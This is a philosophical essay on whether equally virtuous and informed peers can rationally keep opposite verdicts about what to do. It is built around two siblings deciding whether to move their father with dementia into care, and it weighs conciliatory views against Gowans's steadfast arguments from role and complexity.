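# Can equally virtuous and informed people disagree about what to do without either having to revise?

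## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers who work on disagreement ask how a person should respond on learning that someone apparently just as capable has reached a different conclusion. This question belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, and the standard examples concern matters of fact. *Disagreement* (Feldman and Warfield, 2010) opens with two expert weather forecasters who disagree about the weekend and two equally well-informed economists who disagree about interest rates. The same question arises when people disagree about what someone should do. Here people can differ in character as well as in knowledge and intelligence, so a fault of character in one of them might explain the disagreement. But two good people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging may still reach opposite conclusions. Does rationality require either of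 them to change their mind, or at least to become less sure?

Suppose two siblings, Anna and Ben, are both honest, kind and fair, and neither stands to gain from what happens to their father, who has dementia. Years ago, when he was well, he asked them never to move him from his home, and both remember this. He now gets up at night, forgets where he is, and has fallen twice. Anna and Ben have talked to the same doctor, read the same assessments and visited the same care home, and each has told the other everything that seems to matter. Anna concludes that he should go into care, but Ben disagrees.

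The case has two versions. In the first, Anna alone has legal authority to decide where their father lives. Ben can advise and object, but he has only an opinion about what Anna should do. In the second, they must decide together, so a deadlock leaves their father at home, which is what Ben wants.

Both versions depend on a distinction between a verdict and a decision. A verdict is a judgment about what a certain person should do in a certain situation. A decision settles what one will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives a reason for keeping them apart: one can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment, but one can only do a thing or not do it. Its example is a doctor, Laksha, who cannot tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient, and whose colleagues all think it a close call. She can suspend judgment about which is best, but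 while she hesitates she has in effect chosen not to operate. If Anna loses confidence in her verdict, she too still has to decide what to do about her father.

### Three ways of being a peer

An epistemic peer is someone as well placed as you are to answer a given question correctly. Philosophers have defined this more precisely in at least three ways, and some of the dispute about disagreement depends on which definition they are using.

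Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, calls two people peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments that bear on it, and equal in general epistemic virtues "such as intelligence, thoughtfulness, and freedom from bias". Kelly adds that such virtues vary with the subject, since a person can be objective about most things but not at all about the quality of their own work. He thinks our ordinary standards for equal intelligence and thoughtfulness are loose, as they are for height. We can often say truly that two people are the same height, even though no two people are by a strict enough measure. Two people with equally poor judgment can also be peers, though the literature concentrates on people who are likely to be right.

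By a second definition, from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, two people are "likelihood peers" on a question if they are about equally likely to answer it correctly. Their chance of being right depends on ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distraction and bias, among other things, and a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. If Ben knows more about dementia but Anna has spent longer thinking the matter through, they fail Kelly's test, strictly applied, but could still be likelihood peers. Conversely, if Ben did his thinking after three nights without sleep, he might be Anna's equal in evidence and general intellectual virtue but less likely to be right on this occasion.

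The third definition concerns the chance of being right *given that the two disagree*. In Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), you count a friend as a peer on some claim if you think that, should the two of you disagree about it, you are equally likely to be mistaken. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry shows how this differs from the second definition. Someone is very confident that global warming is happening and has not yet heard what Taylor thinks. Taylor knows the expert consensus about as well and respects it about as much, so the two seem equally likely to be right. But if Taylor turned out to deny that global warming is happening, the believer should conclude that Taylor is almost certainly wrong; the entry puts the believer's chance of being the one who is right at over 95 per cent. Taylor is therefore a likelihood peer, which satisfies the second definition, but not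 what the entry calls a "conditional peer", which the third requires.

A simple calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose, for illustration, that the believer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Taylor will disagree. If they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If they disagree, the believer expects to be right with a probability of 95 per cent and Taylor with a probability of 5 per cent. Overall, the believer's chance of being right is only 0.9 of a percentage point higher than Taylor's, which is negligible by everyday standards. But that difference comes entirely from the cases where they disagree, so once they do disagree, the gap is 90 percentage points.

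The entry contrasts Taylor with two students, Janice and Danny, who often get different answers to their mathematics homework. When they have differed, Janice has been right 40 per cent of the time, Danny 40 per cent, and neither 20 per cent. Danny has no reason to expect that he, rather than Janice, will be right the next time they differ, so Janice is his peer in both senses.

Elga defends the third definition by pointing out that it would be odd to call someone your peer on a question while believing that, if you disagreed about it, the mistake would probably be theirs. That seems fair as a point about the word, but it also brings the definition very close to an answer. If Anna thought beforehand that she and Ben would be equally likely to be right in a disagreement about their father, and she learns that they disagree and nothing else relevant, she can hardly remain confident that the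 mistake is Ben's. Kelly's definition leaves far more open. He remarks that two chess players of equal skill do not always draw, and in the same way Anna may think that Ben has weighed things badly this once without thinking him a worse judge in general. Elga allows that one might count a friend as a peer in arithmetic but not on euthanasia, and whether moral opponents qualify as peers at all is a separate dispute.

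The problem can arise even if Anna is not certain that Ben is exactly her equal. Exact equality is an idealisation, as Feldman and Warfield acknowledge, and people can rarely confirm it. In *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, Kraay (2021) adopts Nathan King's suggestion that philosophers should ask the broader question of what you should believe when you have no reason to think yourself better placed than the person who disagrees with you. Most siblings in Anna's position could say they have no such reason.

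### Revising and standing firm

The conciliatory view is that learning of a peer's disagreement requires you to become less confident, or to suspend judgment. Philosophers often state this in terms of credence, a degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If Anna's credence that her father should go into care was 0.9, the conciliatory view requires her to lower it once she learns that Ben disagrees, though versions of the view differ on how far. The steadfast view is that, at least sometimes, you may rationally keep your judgment after learning that a peer disagrees.

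The conciliatory view makes a general claim about peer disagreements, setting aside those in which you have some special reason to think that the other person was distracted or made a slip. The steadfast view only denies that the claim holds in every case. According to Feldman and Warfield, nobody defends the position that one can always safely ignore a peer. David Christensen, a philosopher on the conciliatory side, told the interview site 3:16 that the camps mainly disagree about whether you may dismiss someone's disagreement by relying on the same reasoning that led you to your own opinion. Conciliationists tend to think you may not, while their opponents tend to think you may, at least when the original reasoning was good.

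Here, saying that Anna is "rationally required" to revise means that she must do so "on pain of irrationality", in Feldman and Warfield's phrase. It might be kind of her to give way, or wise for the sake of the family, but neither would show that her confidence was irrational. How people usually respond to disagreement doesn't show what rationality requires either. Kelly mentions evidence from social psychology that people moderate their opinions when others disagree, but sets it aside because the tendency could be good sense or a craven wish to conform. Being rational also doesn't guarantee being right, since a careful person with misleading evidence can reach a false conclusion without any lapse in reasoning.

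The Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates a further complication with a man called Jack, who hears a bump in the night and irrationally concludes that there is an intruder in the house, although he has three cats and two dogs. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder is downstairs. The inference is a reasonable response to what he has just found out, but the resulting belief is still irrational because he never had good grounds for thinking that there was an intruder. Similarly, if Anna reasoned badly about her father from the start, she ought to revise whether or not Ben disagrees. We therefore need to ask both whether Ben's disagreement gives her a new reason to revise and whether her verdict was reasonable in the first place.

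### Good character and good judgment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a moral virtue as a deep, excellent trait of character that shows in what a person notices, feels, wants and expects as well as in what they do. An honest person treats "that would be a lie" as a strong reason in itself, though not always a decisive one, so someone who avoids lying only for fear of exposure is not honest. Virtue comes in degrees, and most people whom we rightly call good have blind spots. It also needs practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and to judge well what to do. In the entry's example, a nice adolescent means well, as a virtuous adult does, but is more likely to make a mess of things because of inexperience and a poor sense of which considerations matter most. In the case of Anna and Ben, "virtuous" means having both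 settled good character and practical wisdom.

Two people can be equally virtuous without being equally reliable. Much of virtue lies in motive and feeling, so Anna could match Ben in overall goodness by being more generous but slightly less perceptive. They could also differ in knowledge. According to the entry, a virtuous adult is fallible and may fail to do what she intended through ignorance she is not to blame for. Since two people can be equally blameless but unequally ignorant, the question about the siblings has to stipulate that they are equally informed and equally good at judging, as well as equally virtuous.

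If the standard of wisdom is set too high, however, the question disappears. The same entry describes practical wisdom as the understanding that enables its possessor to do the right thing "in any given situation", and adults as culpable for mistaken views about what benefits and harms people. If perfect wisdom guaranteed a correct verdict, two perfectly wise people with the same information could disagree only if both verdicts were correct. Any other disagreement would show that one of them was not perfectly wise. Anna and Ben should therefore be understood as highly virtuous, as admirable people actually are, but still capable of error.

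### One situation or two

Anna and Ben are judging the same situation. In the first version of the case, Anna thinks she should move their father and Ben thinks she should not. In the second, they disagree about what they should do together. *Deciding for Others* (Ayars 2022) describes a similar case, in which two people gossip in a coffee shop about a woman called Mary. One thinks Mary should leave her marriage, and the other denies it. They plainly disagree, and Ayars treats their disagreement as a fact that any theory of such judgments must explain.

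Two people can make different plans for their own lives without disagreeing about anything. Ayars imagines one person who plans to go to the beach today and another who is content either to go or to stay at home. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, makes the point with statements of fact. If Alastair says "I live in Colorado" and Dreier says "I do not live in Colorado", the sentences look opposed, but both can be true because "I" refers to a different man each time. When one person says that Anthony ought to give battle and another says that he ought not to, the conflict can't be explained away like this, because both are talking about Anthony.

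Suppose Anna has a neighbour, Clara, whose father is in much the same condition and once made much the same request. Clara decides to keep him at home. Anna's judgement "I should move my father" does not, on its face, contradict Clara's judgement "I should not move mine".

Philosophers disagree about whether they conflict underneath. Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, discusses a claim that Peter Winch made about Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*, in which Captain Vere condemns an innocent man to death. Winch said that he could not have acted as Vere did, but that in a sense Vere had acted rightly. More generally, he held that one person may be correct in saying "this is the right thing for me to do" while another, in a situation not relevantly different, is correct in saying "this is the wrong thing for me to do". Thomas finds this description both compelling and troubling.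 A person's reasons for acting seem to depend on the values at stake, so it is hard to see how two people facing the same values could have reasons to act in opposite ways. Anyone who accepts this will suspect that either Anna or Clara has made a mistake.

Ben's wording may not make clear which of the two kinds of case this is. When he says "I wouldn't move him if it were up to me," he may be describing what he could live with, and Anna can accept that without giving up anything. "You shouldn't move him" contradicts Anna's own verdict on her situation, so only this second statement puts any pressure on her to revise.

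### The thesis at issue

The claim in dispute is that in some situations, two equally virtuous and equally informed people who regard each other as peers reach opposite verdicts about what a certain person should do, and rationality requires neither of them to revise. Christopher Gowans defends a claim of this kind by arguing from how virtuous people make complex practical decisions. The claim does not imply that both verdicts are true, or that Anna and Ben ought to stand firm. Kraay draws the same distinction between being permitted and being required to stand firm in defending the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argues that inquirers may hold their ground in some disagreements but does not argue that they ought to.

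The thesis is modest, but it requires more than the steadfast view supplies. Kelly holds the steadfast view, but he thinks that when two people draw different conclusions from the same evidence, which of them is reasonable will typically depend on which conclusion the evidence supports. If it supports Anna's verdict, she may keep it, and Ben should give his up because he misread the evidence, whatever Anna thinks. For both siblings to keep their verdicts, the same evidence would have to make either verdict reasonable, or something other than the evidence would have to affect what each of them may conclude. A single convincing example would establish the thesis. To refute it, a critic would have to show that in every case like Anna and Ben's at least one of them must revise, either because of the disagreement or because that person's verdict was never reasonable.

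## The case that both should revise

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) describes five friends working out what each owes for dinner. They can all see the total, and they agree to add a 20 per cent tip and split the cost evenly. Two of them do the sum in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The two have done such sums together for years, usually agree, and have been right equally often when they differed. Neither is unusually tired this evening or has drunk more wine than the other, and each feels as sure as usual. Christensen thinks the friend who got $43 should plainly become less confident of that figure. He also thinks, though he finds this a little less obvious, that she should treat $43 and $45 as about equally likely.

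Disagreement can give people reason to revise even when they have reasoned correctly. Suppose someone correctly works out that an 18 per cent tip on $45 is $8.10, but her friends at the table, who are all as good at arithmetic as she is, get $8.20. Until they check with a calculator, she has strong evidence that she has made a mistake, and it would be foolish to remain as confident in her answer as before. Christensen gives a more extreme example, in which an ordinary diner faces 17 arithmetic whizzes who all agree on a different figure. He calls it "gross irrationality" for the diner to hold out against them, even if they happen to be wrong.

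The strongest conciliatory position is the equal weight view, which Elga defends. It holds that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. The view is about how confident you should be, so the friends don't have to believe that they owe $44 each, and Anna and Ben don't have to conclude that their father should spend half the week in care.

### From the restaurant to a general argument

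If there is a correct answer to whether Anna should move her father, she and Ben can't both have it, so at least one of them has made a mistake. Anna already knew she might be wrong, but Ben's disagreement makes it more likely that she is wrong this time. Philosophers call such disagreement higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well she has reasoned rather than about what would be best for her father.

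She then has to ask whose mistake it was. She could go through the considerations again, find as before that her father isn't safe at home, and infer that Ben has misjudged. Conciliationists forbid this. They rely on a principle that Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls independence: when you assess the reliability of someone who disagrees with you, you must not use the reasoning in dispute. Without such a rule, he argues, an amateur could dismiss a large number of experts just by saying that they deny something true. Ben could also dismiss Anna the same way she dismissed him.

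Once Anna sets her disputed reasoning aside, she has no reason to favour her own verdict over Ben's, because they have the same information and judge equally well. She therefore has to think that the mistake is as likely to be hers as his, so she can't remain very confident of her verdict. The same goes for Ben.

Christensen compares the situation to that of two friends whose watches are the same make, a year old and so far reliable. One reads 4:10 and the other 4:20. Neither friend has any reason to trust a watch more because she is wearing it. People differ from watches in that Anna feels the force of her own reasons in a way that she doesn't feel the force of Ben's. Christensen responds by imagining two weather forecasters with equally good records who ask, before looking at the data, which of them is more likely to be mistaken if they disagree. Each should say that the chances are even.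 Each also knows that, if they disagree, she will find her own argument convincing. So when they do disagree, she learns nothing from finding it convincing that she hadn't already allowed for.

Elga adds that giving your own opinion extra weight leads to absurd results. If Anna could assume in each disagreement that the mistake was probably Ben's, then after fifty disagreements she could infer that he was a much worse judge than she was, even though nobody had ever checked either one's judgments.

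The argument assumes that when two people disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake. Christensen limits one of his papers to subjects whose factual status is undisputed, and many philosophers dispute whether morality is factual. Permissivists, who think the same evidence can make more than one attitude rational, would also deny that disagreement always shows that someone reasoned badly.

Christensen argues that peers who disagree should come close to splitting the difference, which suggests how far Anna should move. He imagines two doctors who disagree about which of two illnesses a patient has, each 65 per cent confident in her own diagnosis. If one knows that her colleague is slightly more reliable, she should treat the patient for the illness her colleague favours, even though only her own reasoning feels compelling to her. That makes sense only if she has moved more than halfway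 towards her colleague's opinion. It would be strange if she should hardly move at all when the two were equally reliable.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose two people independently answer a yes-or-no question. The first is right with probability r₁ and the second with probability r₂. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The chance that only the first is right is r₁(1 − r₂), and the chance that only the second is right is r₂(1 − r₁). Given that they disagree, the chance that the first is right is therefore

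r₁(1 − r₂) / [r₁(1 − r₂) + r₂(1 − r₁)].

If r₁ equals r₂, the two terms in the denominator are the same, so when the two people disagree, each has a 1/2 chance of being right, however reliable they are. Greater reliability makes disagreement rarer but doesn't change those odds. Two people who are each right 70 per cent of the time will disagree on 42 per cent of questions, compared with 18 per cent if they are each right 90 per cent of the time and about 2 per cent if they are each right 99 per cent of the time. If one person is more reliable, that person is more likely to be right when they disagree. For example, if the first is right 95 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent, the formula gives 0.095/0.14, or about 0.68, so the first still has to lower their confidence from 95 per cent to about 68 per cent.

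Anna and Ben can't appeal to their good character to avoid revising. If practical wisdom makes people better judges of what to do, wise people will disagree less often, and Anna should be more surprised to disagree with Ben than with a fool. But Ben is as wise as she is, so her wisdom gives her no reason to think that the mistake is his.

The formula makes assumptions that real cases may not meet, including that there are only two possible answers. When there are more, both people may be wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the mathematics students Janice and Danny were each right in 40 per cent of their past disagreements, and both were wrong in the other 20 per cent. The next time they differ, Danny should therefore think his answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

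The formula also treats the two people's errors as independent, but Anna and Ben grew up together and spoke to the same doctor, so they probably share some errors. If they are equally reliable, this makes no difference, because each is the only one who is right equally often, however many errors they share. But if Anna is slightly more reliable, shared errors magnify her advantage. Suppose she is right 95 per cent of the time, Ben is right 90 per cent of the time, and they are both right 89 per cent of the time. Then only Anna is right 6 per cent of the time and only Ben is right 1 per cent of the time, so when they disagree, she is right six times out of seven.

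Finally, the formula leaves out how likely each answer was before anyone considered the particular case. If most families in this position ought to choose residential care, two equally reliable but opposed opinions cancel out, and both siblings should return to that starting probability. Elga's rule allows for this. In a passage that Sherman quotes, Elga asks you to estimate, before thinking the issue through, your chance of being right if such a disagreement arose, and to adopt that estimate when it does. A starting probability that favoured Anna's answer would still not let both siblings keep their views, because Ben would have to move to hers.

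Other people's opinions can also raise confidence. Suppose that care and home are initially equally likely to be right, and that Anna, Ben and their aunt are each right nine times in ten. Anna starts with a credence of 0.9 in her verdict, which falls to 0.5 when she learns that Ben disagrees. If she then learns that their aunt independently reached the same verdict as she did, her credence should return to 0.9. For similar reasons, Christensen denies that giving equal weight always means averaging. Someone with a credence of 0.92 who learns that a peer arrived at 0.91 in much the same way should become more confident, but averaging would make them less confident.

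### When you may discount a peer

Independence would be hard to accept if it required people to take every absurd opinion seriously. Suppose one of the friends in the restaurant announces that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen agrees that the others should hardly change their minds. Checking whether one person's share is bigger than the whole bill is a very reliable test, and the friend who said $450 evidently hadn't tried it. He thinks that the others' near-certainty that $450 was wrong wouldn't be enough by itself to justify dismissing her answer. He imagines a lottery with a million tickets, each printed with three numbers that the holder must add. You add up the numbers on your friend's ticket, find that the total doesn't match the winning number, and remain almost certain that she has lost. She then does the addition herself and says that she has won.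 Unless you think she is joking, you should become far less sure, because you both relied on mental addition, which often goes wrong.

In a harder case, which Christensen adapts from his critics, both friends do the sum repeatedly with pencil, paper and calculator. One gets $43 every time, and the other says she got $45 every time. Many people feel that the first friend may stick to $43, and Christensen largely agrees. Two people who are that careful almost never get different answers, so something odd must have happened. Perhaps one of them is joking, lying or drugged. The first friend can rule out most of these possibilities for herself but not for the other. She could have reasoned this way before seeing the bill, so she isn't relying on the disputed sum. Anna can't reason this way about Ben, because decent and careful people often disagree about when to put a parent into care, so she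 can explain his disagreement without supposing that anything odd has happened.

Kelly objects that independence still forbids sensible reasoning, such as dismissing a Holocaust denier because of the evidence that the Holocaust happened. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin (2025) responds by narrowing the principle, so that you need to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. He imagines two colleagues who are peers on common historical knowledge, one of whom denies that the Black Death happened. The other can't appeal to that common knowledge, but she can rely on a detailed article she has just read. This doesn't help Anna much, because she has no information that Ben lacks, and they disagree about how to weigh the information they share.

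### Whether the original evidence still counts

Kelly's main objection to the equal weight view is that it makes people neglect the evidence they started with. Christensen retells his example using two peers called Right and Wrong. The evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim, which is Right's credence, but Wrong's is 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that both should move equally far when only Wrong misread the evidence. Similarly, if the considerations favour residential care, it seems unfair that Anna should have to revise her view as much as Ben.

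Christensen replies that the equal weight view describes how to respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and that following it doesn't guarantee a rational final opinion. Wrong had reason to hold a credence of 0.2 from the start, and he still has that reason after the compromise. So 0.5 is a rational credence for Right but not for Wrong.

Christensen also argues that the same facts can carry different weight for different people. A third person who studied the original evidence and then heard both opinions should end up below 0.5, because Right's opinion would confirm her own reading. But Right can't treat her own opinion as independent confirmation of itself. Christensen compares this with a drug trial in which you have an even chance of receiving a pill that impairs algebraic reasoning. You should then doubt your answer to an algebra problem, but someone else working on the same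 problem can ignore your pill.

These replies explain how conciliation can take account of the original evidence, but Right, who reasoned well, still has to abandon the credence that her evidence supported because Wrong's opinion happens to be misleading. Christensen acknowledges that this is odd, but thinks it unavoidable for people who can't tell by introspection whether they have made a mistake. He gives the example of a doctor who works out a dose and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 99 per cent of people get such calculations wrong. She must ask someone to check the dose, even if she is one of the 1 per cent who get them right.

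According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kelly has since abandoned his argument that someone in Right's position needn't revise at all. He now thinks that the original evidence and the two opinions both count. On this view, if Anna had weighed things correctly, she would have to revise less than Ben but would usually still have to revise. Michael Titelbaum defends the stronger position that a correct response to the original evidence stays rational however much misleading evidence one has of having reasoned badly. His view lets Anna keep her full confidence if she was right, but it also implies that a diner who did the sum correctly can ignore her friend, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

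### Trust in one's own intuitions

Ralph Wedgwood argues that it is rational to place a special, fundamental trust in one's own intuitions. When Anna thinks of her father wandering at night, it seems to her that leaving him there would be wrong. She has to start from how things seem to her, even if her position and Ben's may look perfectly symmetrical to an outsider.

One answer is that Anna's own perspective includes the belief that Ben is as good a judge as she is, so she doesn't abandon that perspective if the belief makes her less confident. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry adds that Wedgwood's argument may justify too much, since a novice could also appeal to self-trust to ignore an expert. Wedgwood could reply that self-trust has only limited weight, so an expert's opinion can override it. But then self-trust would leave Anna only a little more confident in her own verdict than in Ben's,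 well below the 0.9 she started with.

Christensen gives an example closer to moral intuition. He imagines two friends who can "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime without calculating, and who are extremely accurate, though not infallible. A number strikes one friend as obviously prime and the other as obviously not prime. Neither can offer any further argument, but Christensen thinks each should become less sure, however vivid the impression. The comparison isn't perfect, because anyone with a computer can check the friends' records, and nobody can check moral intuitions that way.

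Peter van Inwagen suggests that someone who disagrees with apparent peers may have an insight that they lack and that he can't put into words. In Richard Feldman's reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes it, two people with equally good eyesight look out at a college lawn, and one seems to see the dean there while the other sees nobody. Neither can share their visual experience with the other, yet Feldman thinks both should become much less confident. Anna may have a feeling for what her father needs that she can't fully explain to Ben, but Ben may have such a feeling too, so she needs some reason to think hers is the better guide.

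### Whether the view undermines itself

Philosophers who reject the equal weight view seem just as capable as those who accept it. As Brian Weatherson points out, the view is itself a philosophical position. Its supporters therefore seem committed to suspending judgment about it.

This wouldn't show that the view is false. Christensen compares the view with a modest principle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. Suppose I have thought casually about a claim for ten minutes and accepted it, and then learn that a thousand people, most of them cleverer and better informed, have thought long and hard about it and have independently and unanimously rejected it. According to the principle, I am no longer justified in believing the claim. This seems clearly right, but if a thousand such people rejected the principle itself, then by its own standard I would no longer be justified in believing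 it. Still, a conciliationist who has to suspend judgment about her own view is badly placed to tell Anna that she must revise. Elga argues that the view should not apply to itself, because a fundamental rule must be dogmatic about its own correctness. Some critics find this arbitrary.

In a recent version of the objection, Jonathan Dixon argues that any defence of conciliation will contain premises that peers dispute, so conciliationists will have to suspend judgment about the defence as well. Justin replies that disagreement doesn't always call for suspending judgment if we think in terms of degrees of confidence. Suppose that eight philosophers each give conciliationism a credence of 0.8 and two give it 0.1. The average is 0.66, so a supporter who adopted it would still think conciliationism more likely true than false. This reply depends on most peers favouring the view, however, and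 Justin himself describes its reception as largely negative.

In his broader defence, he argues that many objections to conciliation are really about a question that extends beyond disagreement, which is whether evidence that you have reasoned badly should change what you believe about the subject itself. He leaves that question open, but thinks that if such evidence should change our beliefs, conciliation probably follows. Anyone who denies that such evidence should change our beliefs, so that Anna can stand firm, would also have to explain what she should do if she learned that a drug had affected her judgment.

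### What peers owe each other

Philosophers who agree that peers should revise disagree about why. Fabienne Peter has argued that peers are accountable to one another when they deliberate together. On this account, when Ben disagrees with Anna, he gives her evidence that she has made a mistake and also makes a claim on her as an equal, much as a person whose foot you are standing on can demand that you move.

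Chaturvedi and Kashyap, in *Conciliation without Command*, argue that the evidence is enough to explain why Anna should revise. They describe a logician who has a credence of 0.9 in some result and then learns that an equally good logician has a credence of 0.1. She should move to 0.5. She should also move to 0.5 if she instead learns that she has taken a drug that makes her answers right only half the time, although in that case nobody has made any claim on her. They also point out that peers can disagree without deliberating together. If Ben had written down his verdict and died before Anna formed hers, finding his note would still give her a reason to lose confidence, though he could no longer hold her to account.

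These examples show that Anna can have reason to revise without owing it to Ben, but they don't show that she owes him nothing. Chaturvedi and Kashyap allow that people engaged in a shared inquiry may have duties to listen to objections and answer them. They also discuss Ripley Stroud's argument that respect for our peers' authority on a question gives us a moral duty to conciliate with them. If Ben told Anna not to worry about what he thinks, he might be able to release her from a duty to him, but she would still have the evidence that she may be wrong. C. Thi Nguyen similarly argues that people who think for themselves have reason to check their judgment against other people's.

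### How many moral beliefs are at risk

If conciliation applies to morality, it could unsettle many moral beliefs. In *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, Cosker-Rowland (2017) considers a version of conciliation on which, other things being equal, you should suspend judgment when your peers are about as confident as you are and split between 40/60 and 60/40. Surveys have found Americans split roughly in half on abortion, the death penalty, same-sex relationships and physician-assisted suicide. In one survey, political philosophers also split evenly on whether justice requires equality. Among moral philosophers, 35 per cent favoured deontology, which bases ethics on duties and rules, 23 per cent consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, 12 per cent virtue ethics, and 30 per cent another view.

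The threat has limits. People who disagree about abortion generally agree that slavery is wrong, and a lone dissenter among twenty peers gives the other nineteen little reason to doubt their view. People may also keep a belief if they have independent reason to think that those who reject it are biased. Ben Sherman argues that supporters of gender equality and same-sex marriage can defend their beliefs this way, since most opponents are dogmatic, attached to the status quo or subject to other biases. Cosker-Rowland isn't convinced, because many supporters are dogmatic too and agreeing with the status quo isn't in itself a fault. Elga and Katia Vavova would limit the threat further by denying that people with deep moral disagreements usually have reason to regard each other as peers.

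Cosker-Rowland concludes that conciliation threatens some of our moral beliefs, and seemingly many, but doesn't lead to general scepticism about morality. The threat is greatest when people respect each other's moral thinking and agree about most other things, because it is then hardest to deny that they are peers. Anna and Ben fit this description better than two strangers on opposite sides of the abortion debate, so Anna's verdict about her father may be more vulnerable to conciliation than her opinion about abortion.

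## Gowans's case for standing firm

In *Moral Virtue and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2010), Christopher Gowans argues that, in some situations, two morally virtuous people who are epistemic peers may disagree about what to do without rationality requiring either to change their judgment. He presents this as a version of the steadfast view. Because his thesis covers only some situations, he can accept everything Christensen claims about restaurant bills.

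Changing one's judgment could mean giving up a verdict or only becoming less sure of it. Suppose Anna's credence that she should move her father drops from 0.9 to 0.6 after she talks to Ben. She is much less confident, but she still thinks moving him is more likely to be right than wrong. If Gowans's thesis is only that both people may keep their verdicts, it allows considerable revision. It still conflicts with the equal weight view, which would give Anna and Ben the same credence, because her verdict requires a credence above 0.5 and his requires one below 0.5. For both to keep their verdicts, it must be rationally permissible for each to give their own judgment at least slightly more weight than the other's.

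### The baseball manager

Gowans argues partly by comparing virtuous people's decisions with other kinds of practical decisions. His example is a baseball manager who has to decide during a game whether to change pitchers. The pitcher, who throws the ball to the opposing batters, tires as the game goes on, but once replaced he normally can't return. The manager loses a good pitcher if he acts too early and may lose the game if he waits too long.

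A baseball manager is deciding whether to replace his pitcher near the end of a game his team leads by one run. The pitcher has been excellent, but he is throwing more slowly than he was an hour ago, and the next batter has often hit well against him. The best replacement has pitched on each of the last two days. The manager thinks he should make the change. His pitching coach, who is equally experienced and has watched the same game, thinks he should wait. It doesn't seem irrational for the manager to listen to the coach, remain convinced that the pitcher should come out, and replace him.

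According to Gowans, the role and responsibilities of the person who decides and the complexity of the decision both favour the steadfast view in such cases. He holds that the decisions of virtuous people share these two features.

### The argument from role

One reconstruction of the argument from role is:

1. In some situations, one person has the role of making a decision and is responsible for it.
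2. That person must decide by their own judgment and may not hand the decision over to someone else.
3. People who had to change their verdicts whenever a peer disagreed would not be deciding by their own judgment.
4. So rationality does not require the responsible person to change their verdict when a peer disagrees.

Anna fits this description in the first version of the case, where she alone has legal authority. If her father is miserable in the care home six months from now, she is the one who will have to explain to him why he is there.

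Someone responsible for a decision plausibly should not hand it over to another person. A manager who let his coach decide would not be doing his job, even if the coach chose well. But the manager can still treat the coach's opinion as evidence. If a radar gun shows that the pitcher's throws have slowed down, the manager may change his mind, and nobody would say that he had handed the decision to the radar gun. The coach's opinion can affect him in the same way. The manager has to judge how much weight to give it, and he still makes the decision even when it has left him less confident. His responsibility even seems to be a reason to listen, because if the team loses, he will find it hard to explain why he gave no weight to someone who is right as often as he is.

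Legal scholars have debated a similar question about judges, whose role also requires them to decide for themselves. A judge on a court with several members can consider only the law and the lawyers' arguments, or she can also treat her colleagues' votes as evidence of the right answer. In *The Votes of Other Judges*, Posner and Vermeule (2016) argue that judges should normally take their colleagues' votes into account, unless this would clearly do the system more harm than good. In *Arguing with Friends*, Baude and Doerfler argue that a judge should give significant weight to the views of others only if they share her basic method of interpreting the law. On their view, a textualist, who goes by the wording of a statute, should hesitate before disagreeing with another textualist, but a pragmatist's disagreement gives her no new reason to hesitate, since she already knew that pragmatists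 approach the law differently.

Neither proposal lets a judge ignore all her colleagues just because she is responsible for her own vote. Baude and Doerfler's restriction wouldn't help Anna much, either. If she and Ben generally think about family duties in the same way, she should take his disagreement seriously, as a textualist judge should when a fellow textualist disagrees with her.

Groups can have good reasons to want each member's own opinion. Suppose three judges each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, independently of one another. If they all vote on their own judgment, the majority will be right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if two of them copy the third. For the same reason, the coach should tell the manager what he really thinks instead of guessing what the manager wants to hear. But this is a reason to report one's own judgment, and people can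 do that without being confident that they are right. A judge can vote as her own reading of the law suggests and still think, after seeing how her colleagues voted, that she has probably made a mistake.

The argument also falls short of Gowans's thesis that neither person has to change. In the first version of the case, Ben has no decision to make, so the argument gives him no reason to hold on to his verdict. His role as an adviser might require him to keep making the case for home care so that Anna hears it properly, but he could do that without believing it, as lawyers do for clients they privately doubt. In the second version, the siblings share the responsibility, so neither can claim that the decision belongs to them alone.

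Perhaps the best reply is that a responsible person must be able to give reasons. Anna can tell her father that he has fallen twice and has nobody to help him at night. It would be strange to tell him that he is going into care because a clear majority of the family's best judges favoured it. A virtuous person also acts from an understanding of what matters in the situation, so Anna should base her verdict on the considerations themselves and let Ben's opinion affect it only when he points out something she has missed or misjudged.

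This explains why Anna shouldn't adopt Ben's verdict merely because it is his, but it doesn't explain why she may stay sure of her own. She can give her father the reasons that persuaded her while admitting, to herself and to him, that someone equally wise found them insufficient.

### The argument from complexity

The manager can't look up the answer to his question, and neither can Anna. One reconstruction of the argument from complexity is:

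1. Some decisions depend on many considerations of different kinds, and there is no agreed method for weighing them against each other.
2. People with good judgment make such decisions by considering the situation as a whole, and they can't fully explain how they reach their verdicts.
3. Two such people can therefore reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake that anyone could point out.
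4. If nobody can point out a mistake, the disagreement does not give either person enough reason to change their verdict.
5. So, in some complex decisions, rationality requires neither person to change their verdict when a peer disagrees.

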